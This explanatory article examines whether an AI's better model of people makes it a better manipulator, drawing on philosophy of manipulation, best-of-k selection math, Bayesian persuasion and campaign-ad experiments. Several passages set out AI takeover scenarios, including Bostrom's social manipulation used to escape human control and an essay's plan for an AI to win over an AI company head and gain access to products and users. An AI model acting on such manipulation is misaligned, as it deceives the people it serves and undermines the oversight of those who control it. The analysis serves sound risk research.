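# Persuasion as prediction plus search: whether a better model of people makes a better manipulator

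## Background: persuasion, manipulation and models of other people

An AI system that can predict how people respond to messages can search among possible messages for one that produces a chosen belief or action. If so, improving the system's model of people also makes it a better manipulator.

Salespeople use prediction and search on a small scale every day. A car dealer who has sold to the same family for ten years knows that the mother stops listening at the word "discount" and worries about her son driving on icy roads. By the time she sits down, the dealer has considered a few openings, dropped the ones that would annoy her, and started talking about brakes. The dealer needs to know her and have more than one line to choose from, but doesn't need to be very eloquent. The argument about AI concerns what happens when the knowledge gets much better and there are four million lines to choose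 from instead of four.

The *listener* is the person, real or simulated, whom the speaker wants to influence. A *world model* is whatever a system uses to predict what will happen, including the effects of its own actions. The *listener model* is the part of the world model that predicts how a listener will respond to a message. A system can have a good world model with little or no listener model. For example, a program that forecasts hurricanes well may have no model of the person reading the forecast. The *message space* is every message, or sequence of messages, the system could send. For a chatbot, that includes whole conversations, in which each message depends on the last reply. *Search* means generating or comparing many candidates from the message space and keeping the one that the listener model predicts will do best.

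Suppose the dealer estimates that mentioning the discount has a 5% chance of producing a sale, resale value 10%, the neighbour's new car 20% and the brakes 30%. The dealer searches these four lines for the one most likely to work and picks the brakes. The dealer could do better by correcting the percentages or by thinking of more lines. If a fifth line would have worked half the time but the dealer never thought of it, even perfect percentages for the other four would not have helped the dealer find it.

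*Persuasion* is communication that changes someone's beliefs, attitudes or actions, whether fairly or unfairly. *Manipulation* is persuasion that works by deceiving people, or by bypassing or exploiting their judgement, instead of giving them good reasons. Researchers define persuasion more or less broadly. Jones and Bergen (2024), in *Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics*, a review of research on persuasion by language models, use the broad sense. They divide persuasion into rational persuasion, which works openly through evidence and argument, and manipulation, which works covertly through weaknesses in how people decide. They use the broad sense partly because a person or machine instructed to change someone's mind will probably mix the two. *Inter-Agent Influence* (2026), a paper about AI agents that influence one another, uses a narrower definition, in which persuasion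 works through compelling arguments or framings, while lies count as deception and threats as coercion. A finding that a model is "more persuasive than people" therefore means different things under the two definitions, and under the broad one it doesn't show whether the model used good arguments or manipulation.

### A true statement chosen for its effect

Manipulation is harder to identify when no one lies. Suppose a patient is hesitating over an operation that one patient in ten does not survive. Some evidence suggests that patients agree more often when told of a 90% survival rate than of a 10% fatality rate. The surgeon knows this and says "ninety percent survive" only for that reason. The statement is true and relevant, but it is unclear whether the surgeon has manipulated the patient.

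Robert Noggle discusses this kind of case in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018), and sorts most philosophical accounts of manipulation into three families: pressure, trickery and the bypassing of reason. If manipulation is pressure, the surgeon has not manipulated the patient, who faces no penalty for refusing. If it is trickery, the answer depends on what counts as a trick. The surgeon has planted no false belief, but Noggle's own early version of this view also covers drawing someone's attention too strongly to what matters less. As for bypassing reason, Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum have an influential definition of manipulation as hidden influence, which includes the surgeon's framing if the patient does not notice it. But their definition excludes a teenager's nagging for a new phone, which most people would call manipulative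 even though nobody could fail to notice it.

Other philosophers look at the speaker's attitude. Claudia Mills wrote that a manipulator treats reasons "not as logical justifiers but as causal levers". Michael Klenk similarly defined manipulation as influencing someone without caring whether the method reveals any reason to do what the manipulator wants. One test is whether the surgeon would have told a falsehood if it would have produced more consent. A surgeon who would have done so was not offering a reason, and told the truth only because it happened to be the most effective thing to say.

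Under Klenk's definition, an AI system that ranks messages only by their predicted effect is manipulative even when the message it chooses is accurate and helpful, because the ranking gives no weight to truth or relevance. On a trickery view, the same system manipulates only when the chosen message misleads. Jones and Bergen suspect that there may be no clear line between rational and manipulative persuasion in many cases, such as the selective use of facts.

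### Foreseeing an effect and aiming at it

The surgeon might not have known about the framing effect, but a speaker with a very good model of the listener knows how each framing will change the listener's response. A commenter made this point under *What should a friendly AI do, in this situation?*, an online post about Albert, a young AI that wants to be transparent with its programmers. The commenter argued that anyone who can reliably predict what you will do after each possible reply cannot help manipulating you, because even informing you changes what you do in a way the speaker foresaw. By this argument, moving the same true findings from plain text to slides would count as manipulation if the AI foresaw a different reaction. Staying silent would not avoid the problem, since a good enough predictor also foresees the effect of silence.

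A nudge is a small change in how a choice appears that steers people towards a better option without forcing them. Defenders of nudges draw the opposite conclusion from a version of this puzzle. The surgeon has to put one of the two numbers first, and since some influence is unavoidable, they argue, choosing it deliberately is not manipulation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry offers a counterexample. Jones is riding to a job interview in a subway car so crowded that he is bound to bump into people. He takes advantage of the crush to bump a rival for the same job out of the door just as it closes. The fact that he could not avoid bumping into people does not excuse what he did to his rival.

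Jones would have jostled his neighbours wherever it sent them, but he pushed the rival because of where the push would send him. Replies can differ in the same way. Suppose a doctor gives a patient a diagnosis because the patient asked and it is true, knowing that it will frighten them. The doctor foresees the fear but doesn't aim at it, and would have used the same words if the patient had seemed likely to take it calmly. A doctor who words the diagnosis to frighten the patient into treatment would have chosen other words if those had been more frightening. Both doctors may have the same listener model and may even say the same sentence.

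A speaker can aim at an effect without manipulating anyone. A teacher who picks an example that a particular pupil will follow is using a listener model to get a result, and hardly anyone would object. The teacher wants the pupil to see the reason, so an example that drew out the right answer but left the pupil confused would be no use.

So foresight alone does not make manipulation unavoidable, but part of the puzzle remains, because ignoring the forecasts is also a decision once a speaker has them. If Albert picked at random among the true replies, the forecasts would not affect the choice, but Albert would sometimes give a reply that Albert knew the programmers would misunderstand. A manipulator also does not need a worked-out plan to mislead. Marcia Baron, another philosopher the entry discusses, argues that it is enough to want someone to do something and to be reckless about how one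 gets them to do it, and that manipulators need not be aware of their aims.

### Whether a machine without intentions can manipulate

People can have aims and be reckless, but it is much less clear that a recommendation algorithm can. Jessica Pepp and co-authors discuss this problem in the paper "Manipulative Machines" and explain it in plain terms in Cardiff University's *Can Machines Manipulate Us?* (2024).

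In one hypothetical example, an engineer at Instagram builds an algorithm to suggest videos and advertisements that will interest users, measuring interest by viewing time and clicks. After some training, the algorithm shows American users extremist videos urging insurrection, together with advertisements for guns. Some users keep watching because they like the videos, while others find them repulsive but cannot look away. At least the second group seems to have been manipulated, although the engineer had no idea that this would happen and the algorithm does not seem to have intentions of any kind.

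The authors reject, as it stands, a definition that leaves out intention and calls any influence on beliefs, emotions or desires manipulation if it bypasses rational decision-making. Their counterexample is a man named Daniel, who is three months sober and has left a destructive relationship built on drinking. At dinner he sees a stranger who looks very like his former partner, and his desire to get drunk returns strongly. Seeing the stranger has changed what Daniel wants without going through his reason, but the stranger has not manipulated him.

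They fix this by adding a second condition. The behaviour must tend to influence people in ways that bypass their rational decision-making, and this tendency must also partly explain why the behaviour exists. The algorithm shows the videos partly because they keep people watching longer than they would rationally choose to. The stranger's looks, by contrast, are not explained by their effect on Daniel. They count the algorithm itself as the manipulator and want companies to take precautions before releasing such systems, whatever the engineers intended.

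Any system that searches for messages by predicted effect meets the second condition almost automatically, because it chooses each message for that effect. Whether it also meets the first condition, that the effect came about by bypassing the listener's judgement, remains open.

Other accounts of manipulation can be applied to a machine that may have no intentions. In *Alignment of Language Agents* (2021), Zachary Kenton and colleagues define manipulation by a language agent mostly in terms of what happens to the human, who responds because the agent has bypassed their deliberation, given them a faulty mental state or put them under pressure. They grant that this definition may be too broad, since it could include frightening pictures of what smoking does to people. Jones and Bergen look at causes instead. A language model might produce manipulative text because its training data contained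 examples, because training rewarded it for persuading people, or because it was instructed to. They call deception *strategic* when it depends on rewards or instructions, so that the same system gives true answers once the incentive changes. An experimenter can check for this without first deciding whether the system intends anything.

### How the argument developed

Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) gave the idea a prominent early form by including social manipulation among six "superpowers" that would matter to an AI trying to take control of the world. *Superintelligence 8*, a reading-group summary of the chapter, lists the other five as intelligence amplification (the AI improving its own intelligence), strategizing, hacking, technology research and economic productivity. The AI could use social manipulation to escape human control, win support and get people to do what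 it wants. By Bostrom's definition, an AI has such a power only if its ability substantially exceeds the combined abilities of the rest of global civilization, not just those of the best human manipulator. He also thought that an AI might start without the skill and acquire it, for instance by using strong AI research skills to give itself social skills.

Seven years later Beth Barnes, an AI safety researcher, asked whether persuasion might become dangerous well before anything that powerful exists. Her essay *Risks from AI persuasion* (2021) draws heavily on the ideas of Carl Shulman. Barnes claimed that persuasion is a natural, profitable and easily trained use of machine learning, and she described degrees of it that one could in principle test:

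- Under *highly competent persuasion*, a person knows that the AI may lie and may show fabricated video, and talks to it for as long as they like. There is then an even chance that they trust it above other sources for the next few days.
- A *companion bot* has an even chance of forming an emotional bond with its user within some months, and then affects the user's opinions about as much as a charismatic, opinionated partner would.
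- An *assistant bot* is so reliable on everyday matters that its user has an even chance of turning to it for advice on questions they cannot check, and lets it filter their news.

Barnes gave the first a 15% chance of arriving at least a year before AI capable of long-range strategic planning, and each of the others a 30% chance, but called these figures "very made-up". She also estimated the cost of training data for such a system and considered an evolutionary reason to expect people to resist it.

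Her essay describes two ways the persuasion could work. In the first, the AI knows a lot about the causal structure of a person's beliefs, meaning which beliefs support which others, and uses this to target what it says. This is the listener model in the argument. In the second, persuading most people relies largely on standard tactics, rhetorical flourish, and faked empathy and group membership, which would require much less knowledge of the individual.

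In February 2025, *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* restated the concern for systems more capable than people. The paper argues that such systems could be more persuasive than people because of greater knowledge, better reasoning, stronger psychological skill and a willingness to ignore ethical limits. It also argues that people have some defences against manipulation by other people, but that a superintelligent system could plausibly discover strategies quite unlike the ones those defences prepare us for.

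Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares gave the most general version of this idea in 2025 with their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. An online supplement, *More on Intelligence as Prediction and Steering*, divides the work of intelligence into *prediction*, which is anticipating what one will observe, and *steering*, which is bringing about a chosen outcome and includes planning, decision-making and design.

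Yudkowsky and Soares hold that prediction has an objective measure because it can be checked against what happens, but the scoring rule has to be chosen with care. If a system correctly believes an event is 80% likely, and its reward is the probability it gave to whatever happened, honest reporting earns 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68 on average. (Yudkowsky and Soares print 0.64, which leaves out the second term.) Claiming 100% certainty earns 0.8, so this rule rewards overconfidence. If the reward is the logarithm of that probability instead, honest reporting does best, and AI developers do train models to predict in this way. Two minds with the same starting information will therefore tend towards the same predictions as they improve.

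Good predictors tend to converge on the same predictions, but they can steer toward different outcomes, just as two equally skilled generals can want opposite things. Yudkowsky and Soares support this distinction with the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem, which says roughly that anything pursuing some outcomes over others either wastes resources or behaves as if it had a set of probabilities and a *utility function*, which assigns a value to each outcome. They argue that training can correct the probabilities, but the utility function can be anything. They add that real systems do not keep prediction and steering in separate modules, since predicting well requires planning, running experiments and choosing what to think about next.

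Their example of narrow steering is Stockfish, a chess program that drives the game towards checkmate whatever the human opponent tries. They do not discuss persuasion in this piece. Extending the example to manipulation requires replacing the chessboard with a listener and assuming that a system could predict a person's replies well enough to choose words that lead to the same belief however the person replies.

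## The argument, premise by premise

Stockfish, the chess program in the supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, has the rules of chess built in and can work out exactly what each move does to the board. A persuader can only estimate what a message will do to a person. To set out the argument, call the listener x, the chosen belief or action y, and the message space M. The best message is the m in M that makes y most likely:

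m* = argmax over m in M of P(y | do(m), x)

"Argmax" means the option that gives the largest value, and P(y | do(m), x) is the probability of y if the system sends m to listener x. The "do" distinguishes sending someone a message from observing that they received one. People who get yacht catalogues own more yachts than other people, but posting the catalogue to random households will sell very few yachts.

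Kokotajlo (2020), in *Persuasion Tools*, quotes a version of this without symbols. The cryptographer Wei Dai imagined a system that lets a user enter any conclusion and a target audience, then returns the most convincing arguments. The conclusion is y, the audience is x, and the returned argument is m*.

A real system never has the true probabilities. It has the listener model's estimates, and it sends the message with the highest estimate. The argument that this will work rests on four premises:

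1. *Existence.* At least one message that the system could write and deliver would produce the target in this listener.
2. *Prediction.* A more capable system predicts the listener's responses better.
3. *Search.* Messages that score well on the listener model also work on the person.
4. *Correction.* The system can fix its remaining errors using feedback that it can actually get.

If the car dealer's estimates can be off by five points, a line about the brakes that works 30% of the time and one about the neighbour's new car that works 20% of the time could both be estimated at 25%. The dealer might then pick the worse line, which is ten points less likely to work. With any number of candidates, if no estimate is off by more than ε, the message with the highest estimate is at most 2ε less likely to work than the best candidate. So if one candidate would work 90% of the time and no estimate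 is off by more than five points, the system's choice will work at least 80% of the time.

The words "no estimate" matter a lot. A model that is right about 999,999 messages but wildly overrates one has excellent average accuracy, but a search through all million may well pick that one.

### What each premise claims

A user called trevor1 stated the existence premise directly in a post on the Effective Altruism Forum. The post claimed that there should be a string of 50 to 200 words that convinces more than 30% of people that the welfare of wild animals is really important, and that a superintelligence could write it. One commenter replied that the most influential tweets are probably already close to the limit for a single message to everyone, but that a superintelligence writing separately for each reader might have no limit. Another was sure that an AI could sell them a $50 product but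 could never talk them into violence against a loved one. A third doubted the claim unless "convinces" meant little more than ticking a box on a survey right after reading.

These people disagree partly because they have different x and y in mind. For most listeners, there may be a message that would get them to buy a cheap product, but no message would get most of them to hurt their children.

The size of the message space depends on what counts as a message. A commenter under *Slightly-Super Persuasion Will Do*, an online essay about AI and political power, pointed out that Charles Manson controlled his followers through drugs and power games as well as words, and that the same words have a different effect coming from a big, frightening man than from a child. Another commenter answered that AI systems can already produce images, video and sound, and could recruit a charismatic person to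 speak for them. Including any of these enlarges the message space and makes the existence premise easier to believe, but the listener model then has to predict responses to them too.

Even when a working message exists, the system still has to find it. A defence lawyer choosing which of 30 true facts to tell the jury has more than a billion possible selections. In *When and Why is Persuasion Hard?*, Wojtowicz (2024) studies the problem of deciding whether some selection from a set of facts would raise a listener's belief in a claim above a threshold, and shows that it is *NP-complete*. Anyone can quickly check a proposed selection, but no known method finds one quickly in every case, and in the worst case the work may grow exponentially with the number of facts. The problem is hard because facts change each other's meaning. For example, the defendant's key to the flat looks incriminating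 until the jury hears that the landlord gave one to everybody in the building.

The printed proof has a gap because it treats sets with no member common to all of them as if no two of them overlapped. The theorem still holds, since a proof from another standard hard problem, set cover, gives the same result. But the theorem covers only the worst case. In an example that Wojtowicz gives, each fact is one noisy measurement and the persuader wants the average to look high, so cherry-picking is easy because the persuader can just report the high measurements. The listener in this model is also rather trusting, since they update on every fact they hear but never wonder why the lawyer left the others out. The theorem does establish that accurate prediction and successful search are separate achievements, because a system with a flawless listener model could score any selection of facts instantly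 and might still have a billion selections to score.

The prediction premise can fail if a system becomes more capable without improving its model of the listener. People may also be predictable only up to a limit, however capable the system becomes. *The Power of Intelligence*, an online investigation of what a superintelligence could do, argues that predictions about the human brain have such a limit.

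If the predictions are good, the search premise seems almost obvious. Another commenter on *Slightly-Super Persuasion Will Do* wrote that anyone who can simulate a person accurately can test many arguments on the simulation and see which work best, which turns persuasion into an optimisation problem. The commenter who had brought up Manson thought most persuasion was messier than this, but admitted to having no real argument against it. But the simulation has to be accurate, and a comment under another online post, *my brush with superhuman persuasion*, warns that language models playing the part of users have weaknesses that real people don't share, so a system can learn to persuade only the simulation.

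A persuader can correct its mistakes between listeners or during a single conversation. A company can send two versions of an advertisement to different customers and update its model with the results. A dealer who sees a customer wince at the word "discount" can change the subject at once, and may not need to have predicted the wince. Correction during a conversation, called *closed-loop steering*, can make up for a poor model of the listener as long as early mistakes don't end the conversation. Both kinds of correction need feedback that measures the right outcome. *Risks from AI persuasion* notes that it is easy to ask people what they think immediately afterwards, but their answers show only a short-term effect and may not be what they actually believe. It is harder to find out whether their beliefs and behaviour have changed for good.

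### A weak conclusion and a strong one

People who accept the argument can draw a weak or a strong conclusion from it. The *weak conclusion* is that a system with a better model of its listeners will, on average, have a larger effect on them. The *strong conclusion* is that a capable enough system could get almost any listener to believe or do almost anything. Many outcomes fall between the two. For example, the few days of trust in Barnes's "highly competent persuasion" would be alarming, but far short of that level of control.

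The weak conclusion requires only that some messages work better than others, that the listener model ranks them better than chance and improves as the system does, and that the ranking holds up among the candidates the system actually compares. It doesn't require a message that could make people act against their strongest commitments. The system could also do without correction, although feedback would help.

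The strong conclusion requires that a working message exist for nearly every pair of listener and target, including targets that the listener has strong reasons to resist. The listener model has to be accurate about one particular person, and about kinds of messages that nobody has sent before, because ordinary messages plainly don't control people. It also has to stay accurate for whichever messages the search ranks highest. No model will start out that good, so the system also has to correct it, using feedback collected before the listener walks away or somebody switches the system off. Evidence for the weak conclusion, such as an experiment in which a better model wrote somewhat more persuasive messages, is therefore only slight evidence for the strong one.

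### The gain from picking the best of k messages

A simple model shows how large the gain in the weak conclusion might be. Researchers usually measure *persuasive effect* against a control group. If 40% of people who read nothing support a policy, and 48% of those who read a message do, the message has an effect of 8 percentage points (pp). In *best-of-k selection*, a system drafts k messages, scores each with its listener model, and sends the one with the highest score.

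Suppose that the true effects of the drafts follow a normal distribution (a bell curve) with mean μ and standard deviation σ, that the drafts are independent of one another, and that the scores and the true effects are jointly normal with correlation ρ. A ρ of 0 means that the scores are useless for ranking the drafts, and a ρ of 1 means that they are perfect. The derivation takes three steps:

1. Convert each score to a standard score z, the number of standard deviations by which it is above or below the average score.
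2. A draft with standard score z has an expected true effect of μ + ρσz. If the scores are useless, the best guess for every draft is just μ. If they are perfect, a draft that scores one standard deviation above average really is σ better than average.
3. The system picks the draft with the largest z. Write e(k) for the average value of the largest of k draws from a standard normal distribution, which has mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The expected effect of the chosen message is then

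μ + ρσe(k)

An exact expression for e(k) follows from the formula that Cook (2022), in *Order statistics for normal distributions*, gives for ranked draws:

e(k) = k ∫ x φ(x) Φ(x)^(k−1) dx

Here φ(x) is the height of the bell curve at x, Φ(x) is the chance that a single draw falls below x, and the integral runs over all x. Any of the k draws could be the largest, which gives the factor k, and the other k − 1 must all fall below it. The result is about 1.63 for 12 draws, 3.24 for 1,000 and 4.86 for a million. *Accurate approximation of the expected value, standard deviation, and probability density function* gives a formula simple enough for a pocket calculator, (0.2069 ln(ln k) + 0.942)^4, which comes within about 0.01 of all three.

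Suppose the average draft has an effect of 8 pp and σ is 2 pp. If a system uses a mediocre predictor (ρ = 0.3) to choose among 12 drafts, the expected effect of its choice is 8 + 0.3 × 2 × 1.63, or about 9.0 pp. Raising ρ to 0.9 with the same number of drafts increases the expected effect to about 10.9 pp. Keeping ρ at 0.3 but choosing from a million drafts also increases it to about 10.9 pp.

| Correlation ρ | 12 drafts | 1,000 drafts | 1,000,000 drafts |
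|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 9.0 pp | 9.9 pp | 10.9 pp |
| 0.6 | 10.0 pp | 11.9 pp | 13.8 pp |
| 0.9 | 10.9 pp | 13.8 pp | 16.8 pp |
| 1.0 | 11.3 pp | 14.5 pp | 17.7 pp |

The gain over an average draft therefore rises in proportion to the correlation ρ, but only slowly with the number of drafts k. Tripling ρ triples the gain, but tripling the gain through search alone takes about 90,000 times as many drafts. Gwern's *Calculating The Gaussian Expected Maximum* gives a simple upper bound on e(k), √(2 ln k), which shows how slowly it grows. However, ρ cannot exceed 1, while a system can always write more drafts. *A new coefficient* (Brogden, 1949), a paper on selection tests, cites an earlier result that interprets ρ as the share of a perfect predictor's gain that the real predictor achieves. This holds when the predictor and the outcome have similarly shaped distributions and a linear relation,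 so under those conditions a predictor with ρ = 0.3 gets 30% of the gain a perfect one would.

Geneticists have tested nearly the same formula for embryo selection. *Screening Human Embryos for Polygenic Traits Has Limited Utility* (Karavani, Zuk and colleagues, 2019) estimates how much taller a child would be if parents using IVF chose the embryo with the highest genetic score for height. The study simulated embryos from real people's genomes and varied the score's accuracy by building it from chromosome 1 alone, then chromosomes 1 and 2, and so on up to all 22. At each level of accuracy, the average gain was close to what the formula predicts. With ten embryos and a score that explains about a quarter of the variation in height (a correlation of about 0.5), the predicted gain was about 3 cm. Doubling the variation explained would multiply the correlation and the gain by √2, raising the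 gain to about 4.24 cm. The paper puts the gain from 1,000 embryos at about 1.7 times the gain from ten. Exact values of e(k) give a ratio of 2.1, which is still a small increase for a hundred times as many embryos.

The formula gives an average, and the candidate with the highest score is often not the best one. In Gwern's simulations with a correlation of 0.25 and 12 candidates, the top-scoring candidate was the best about 16% of the time, compared with 8% for a random pick. To have an even chance of finding the best of 100, a predictor needs a correlation of about 0.91. Carmi Lab's *Questions and answers on our paper* similarly reports that in real families with an average of ten grown children, the child with the highest score for height was the tallest in only a quarter of families. This is a much bigger problem for a persuader who needs the single message that would work on a stubborn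 listener than for one who just wants a good message.

No effect in the table resembles control, either. Even a perfect predictor with a million drafts gets less than 18 pp. To reach 90 pp, it would need a draft 41 standard deviations above average, which by Gwern's bound would take at least 10^365 drafts. If the strong conclusion is true, longer best-of-k selection on messages like these can't be the reason.

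### Where the formula could fail

Message effects may not follow a normal distribution. If a few rare messages are far more powerful than that distribution allows, more search would help much more than the table shows. The straight-line relation between score and effect may also break down at the highest scores, because a search for high scores also finds the messages that the model most overrates. More search could then bring little gain, or even make the result worse.

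The drafts' scores are probably not independent either, because drafts from one language model tend to resemble each other. The embryos in the height study are siblings, so their scores share half their variance, and Karavani and colleagues had to allow for this. If the scores of different drafts have a correlation of c, the gain is multiplied by √(1 − c). With c = 0.5, the gain from 12 drafts and a mediocre predictor falls from 0.98 pp to 0.69 pp.

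A predictor's correlation with true effects also depends on how much those effects vary among the messages tested. Suppose a researcher tests a predictor on messages ranging from incoherent rants to polished appeals, whose true effects have a standard deviation of 6 pp, and finds a correlation of 0.9. A system then uses that predictor to choose among polished drafts whose true effects have a standard deviation of only 2 pp. If the predictor's errors stay the same size, the correlation falls to about 0.57. Carmi Lab describes a related problem with genetic scores, which are less accurate at telling siblings apart than strangers, though part of the reason is that strangers also differ in ancestry and upbringing.

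Finally, the formula treats μ and σ as fixed, but a good listener model could help a system write better drafts as well as choose between them. Raising the average draft's effect from 8 pp to 12 pp would add more than raising ρ from 0.3 to 0.9 with 12 drafts. Trust could also raise the average. *Powerful misaligned AIs may be extremely persuasive, especially absent mitigations*, an online post, argues that believing the AI will usually be in people's interest, so the question is whether they notice when something it tells them is off. The post rejects the picture of a salesman looking for the right line. An AI trusted in this way might get a large effect from the first draft of almost anything, with very little search.

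### Whether slight superiority would be enough

*Slightly-Super Persuasion Will Do* argues that the strong conclusion isn't needed, because an AI only slightly more persuasive than the best humans could already do great damage. The essay responds to a friend's objection that power is mostly an efficient market, in which people have already taken the easy opportunities, and that society pushes back. A server can be hacked from one minute to the next, the friend argued, but people notice strange events and adapt to new tricks. The essay answers that Lenin, Hitler and Napoleon took over countries with ordinary human abilities, so an AI should be able to choose a human proxy and help that person do the same. It presents this as a lower bound on what is possible, not a prediction, on the grounds that there are faster routes to power.

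The essay argues that the dictators' success wasn't all luck. Lenin and Hitler wrote about their plans years before carrying them out, and such open ambition is much rarer in the general population than among dictators, which suggests that skill had something to do with it. To the extent that luck did matter, an AI could back many proxies and put more effort into the ones who make progress. If each of 100 proxies had an independent 1% chance, the chance that at least one succeeded would be 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63%. But the proxies would not be independent, because they would compete for the same followers, and a government that caught one would start looking for the rest. The friend's point about pushback therefore applies more strongly to a hundred attempts than to one.

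Scale is a better reason to worry about a slight advantage. Barnes takes as a lower bound on possible persuasion what the most charismatic humans could achieve with plenty of time and information about their target. Barnes also notes that the shortage of human time for personal conversation severely limits existing persuasion. An AI that only matched those people could talk to millions of listeners at once. Even the extra 1 percentage point from choosing the best of 12 drafts with a mediocre predictor would persuade about 10,000 more people per million, which could decide a close election. This argument needs only the weak conclusion, but it also assumes that the effect lasts until polling day and that opponents aren't doing the same thing.

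The essay also cites "AI psychosis", in which people who talk at length with a chatbot develop delusions and sometimes wreck their lives over them. It treats these cases as proof that AIs can already "hack" some humans. They are evidence that some people are very vulnerable to some messages. But nobody chose those people or those delusions in advance, and the essay grants that the people affected are probably more mentally ill than average. The cases therefore provide little evidence about whether a system could choose a person and a belief, then convince that person of it.

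The essay's most worrying scenario depends on an AI persuading one particular person, the head of a leading AI company. Success could give the AI access to the company's products, to the code that its models write for other firms, and to hundreds of millions of users. According to the essay, these executives would be unusually easy to persuade because they already expect AI to turn out well and are fond of what they have built. Even if that is true, an extra percentage point of success, which would win over another 10,000 people among a million voters, would barely change the odds with one executive. Only a few people hold that position, so the AI cannot make up for a low success rate by trying thousands of others, and a clumsy attempt might get it shut down.

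## Whether a message that would work exists

An AI trying to persuade a particular executive can succeed only if some message it could send would change that person's mind. If there is no such message, even a perfect model of the listener can only predict each failure. Nobody can test every possible message on a person, so the evidence on whether such a message exists is indirect. The most exact evidence concerns a listener who never makes a mistake.

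### The prosecutor and the judge

Kamenica and Gentzkow (2011), in *Bayesian Persuasion*, asked whether a speaker can benefit from trying to persuade a listener who knows what the speaker is doing and reasons perfectly. Their example is a prosecutor who wants a conviction whether or not the defendant is guilty. The judge wants the right verdict, so she convicts when she is at least 50% sure of guilt. Both know that 30% of defendants are guilty. The prosecutor chooses how to investigate, such as which forensic tests to order, but must by law report the results fully and honestly.

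Without an investigation, the judge always acquits. If the investigation always reveals the truth, she convicts 30% of the time. The prosecutor can get more convictions by choosing a test that, out of 100 defendants, flags all 30 who are guilty and 30 of the 70 who are innocent. A flagged defendant is then guilty half the time, which is just enough for the judge to convict, so she convicts 60 people. She knows that 70 of the 100 are innocent and that the prosecutor picked the test to get convictions. But ignoring the test would not help her, since she reaches 70 correct verdicts either way.

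No other test would win more than 60 convictions. If the judge expected the report to raise her belief on average, she should have raised it already. Her beliefs after the report, averaged over all the reports she might receive, must therefore equal the 30% she started with. Let q be the share of cases in which she convicts. Her belief is at least 0.5 in those cases and at least 0 in the others, so

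0.3 ≥ 0.5q, which gives q ≤ 0.6

In general, a listener who starts with belief p and acts at belief t or above, where t is higher than p, will act at most p/t of the time. A judge who had to be 90% sure would convict at most a third of defendants. If the listener gives a claim one chance in a thousand of being true and has to be 50% sure to act on it, the limit is 0.2%. If everyone were like this judge, the strong conclusion would be false.

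The limit applies to how often a convincing message is available, so a single message can still be very convincing, as a filmed confession might be. But if the judge knew that the prosecutor could produce such a film for any defendant, the film would be worthless as evidence. Similarly, a listener learns little from being convinced by a system that searches for whatever works if they know it would have found a convincing case for either side.

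### Listeners who misjudge the sender

The 60% limit holds because the judge knows the prosecutor's policy and updates correctly on the report. The model requires honest reports, but allowing lies would not raise the limit, because a judge who knew the prosecutor could lie would trust the reports less. The model also excludes bribes and threats, which would change what the judge stands to gain or lose.

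Suppose the prosecutor secretly reruns the sloppy test whenever it clears someone, and reports only the last result. With up to two runs, the test flags about 67% of innocent defendants, and the judge convicts 77% of all defendants. With up to five runs, she convicts 96%. She reasons correctly from the results she sees, but she assumes that the prosecutor runs the test only once.

Other listeners know roughly where their information comes from but combine it badly. Someone who reads the same rumour from ten accounts may count ten witnesses even though one person runs them all. Economists call this *correlation neglect*, and experiments have found it in people. Levy, Moreno de Barreda and Razin (2022), in *Persuasion with Correlation Neglect*, calculated how far a sender could exploit it. In their example, a claim is equally likely to be true or false, and the sender wants the listener to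 become at least two-thirds sure of whichever answer is wrong. The sender succeeds a third of the time with one signal, half the time with three and two-thirds of the time with ten. The success rate approaches 100% as the number of signals grows.

The trick can be done with ten signals, each of which the listener knows to match the truth 60% of the time. When the claim is true, the sender makes all ten signals come out "true" in a third of cases and exactly four in the rest. Each signal still comes out "true" 60% of the time, so checking any one of them would reveal nothing wrong. But a listener who sees four "true" and six "false" signals, and treats them as independent, ends up only about 31% confident in a true claim.

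Levy and colleagues present this as a worst case, because the sender controls every signal and the listener never suspects that the signals are connected. A listener who knew the arrangement would work out the truth every time. Real people are somewhere between the unsuspecting listener and the judge, probably depending on the subject and on how much they know about the sender.

The sender can also misjudge the listener. Robertson studied the same courtroom with a judge who minds a wrongful conviction more than she values a just verdict. The prosecutor can gain even if this aversion is extreme, but only if the prosecutor doesn't underestimate it. The sloppy test leaves the judge exactly 50% sure, so if she needs to be 55% sure, she acquits everyone, and the prosecutor would have done better by revealing the truth. Overestimating the aversion hurts the prosecutor much less. A test designed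 for a judge who needs to be 75% sure would still win 40% of cases before one who needs to be only 50% sure.

Language models can learn this kind of selective disclosure. In *Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models*, Cheng and You (2025) trained a small model by rewarding it for moving its listener towards a chosen position, and it became significantly more persuasive. The listeners were also language models, so the result is not evidence of how far people would move.

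### How much real messages differ

Research on real voters has to start from messages that people have already sent. *How Experiments Help Campaigns Persuade Voters* (Hewitt, Broockman and colleagues, 2024) analysed 146 experiments that American campaigns ran in 2018 and 2020 through the company Swayable. The experiments tested 617 video advertisements, all for Democrats or against Republicans, on more than 500,000 people. Participants watched either an advertisement or a public service film on a subject such as texting while driving, then answered questions about how they would vote. The archive includes every experiment of this type that the company ran, so campaigns could not leave out their failures.

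The measured effects differ partly by chance, since each advertisement had only a few hundred viewers, so Hewitt and colleagues estimated how much of the variation was real. The first two columns of numbers in the table show the average effect on vote choice and the standard deviation of the true effects. The last column shows an extrapolation, the expected effect of the best of a million such advertisements if the effects follow a bell curve and the predictor is perfect.

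| Elections | Average effect | Standard deviation | Best of a million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018, mostly below presidential level | 2.3 pp | 1.4 pp | 9.1 pp |
| 2020, below presidential level | 1.2 pp | 0.5 pp | 3.6 pp |
| 2020, presidential | 0.8 pp | 0.3 pp | 2.3 pp |

The article's text gives the 2018 standard deviation as 1.5, which *Errata for How Experiments Help Campaigns Persuade Voters* corrects to 1.4. In each set of elections, the standard deviation is roughly half the average or a little less, so an advertisement 50% more effective than average is not unusual. A campaign with millions of viewers would want to find one. But the absolute differences are tiny, and viewers gave their answers right after watching. According to the errata, effects in surveys are roughly 100 times those in the field. Kalla and Broockman similarly concluded from 49 field experiments that campaign contact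 in American general elections almost always fails to persuade meaningful numbers of voters.

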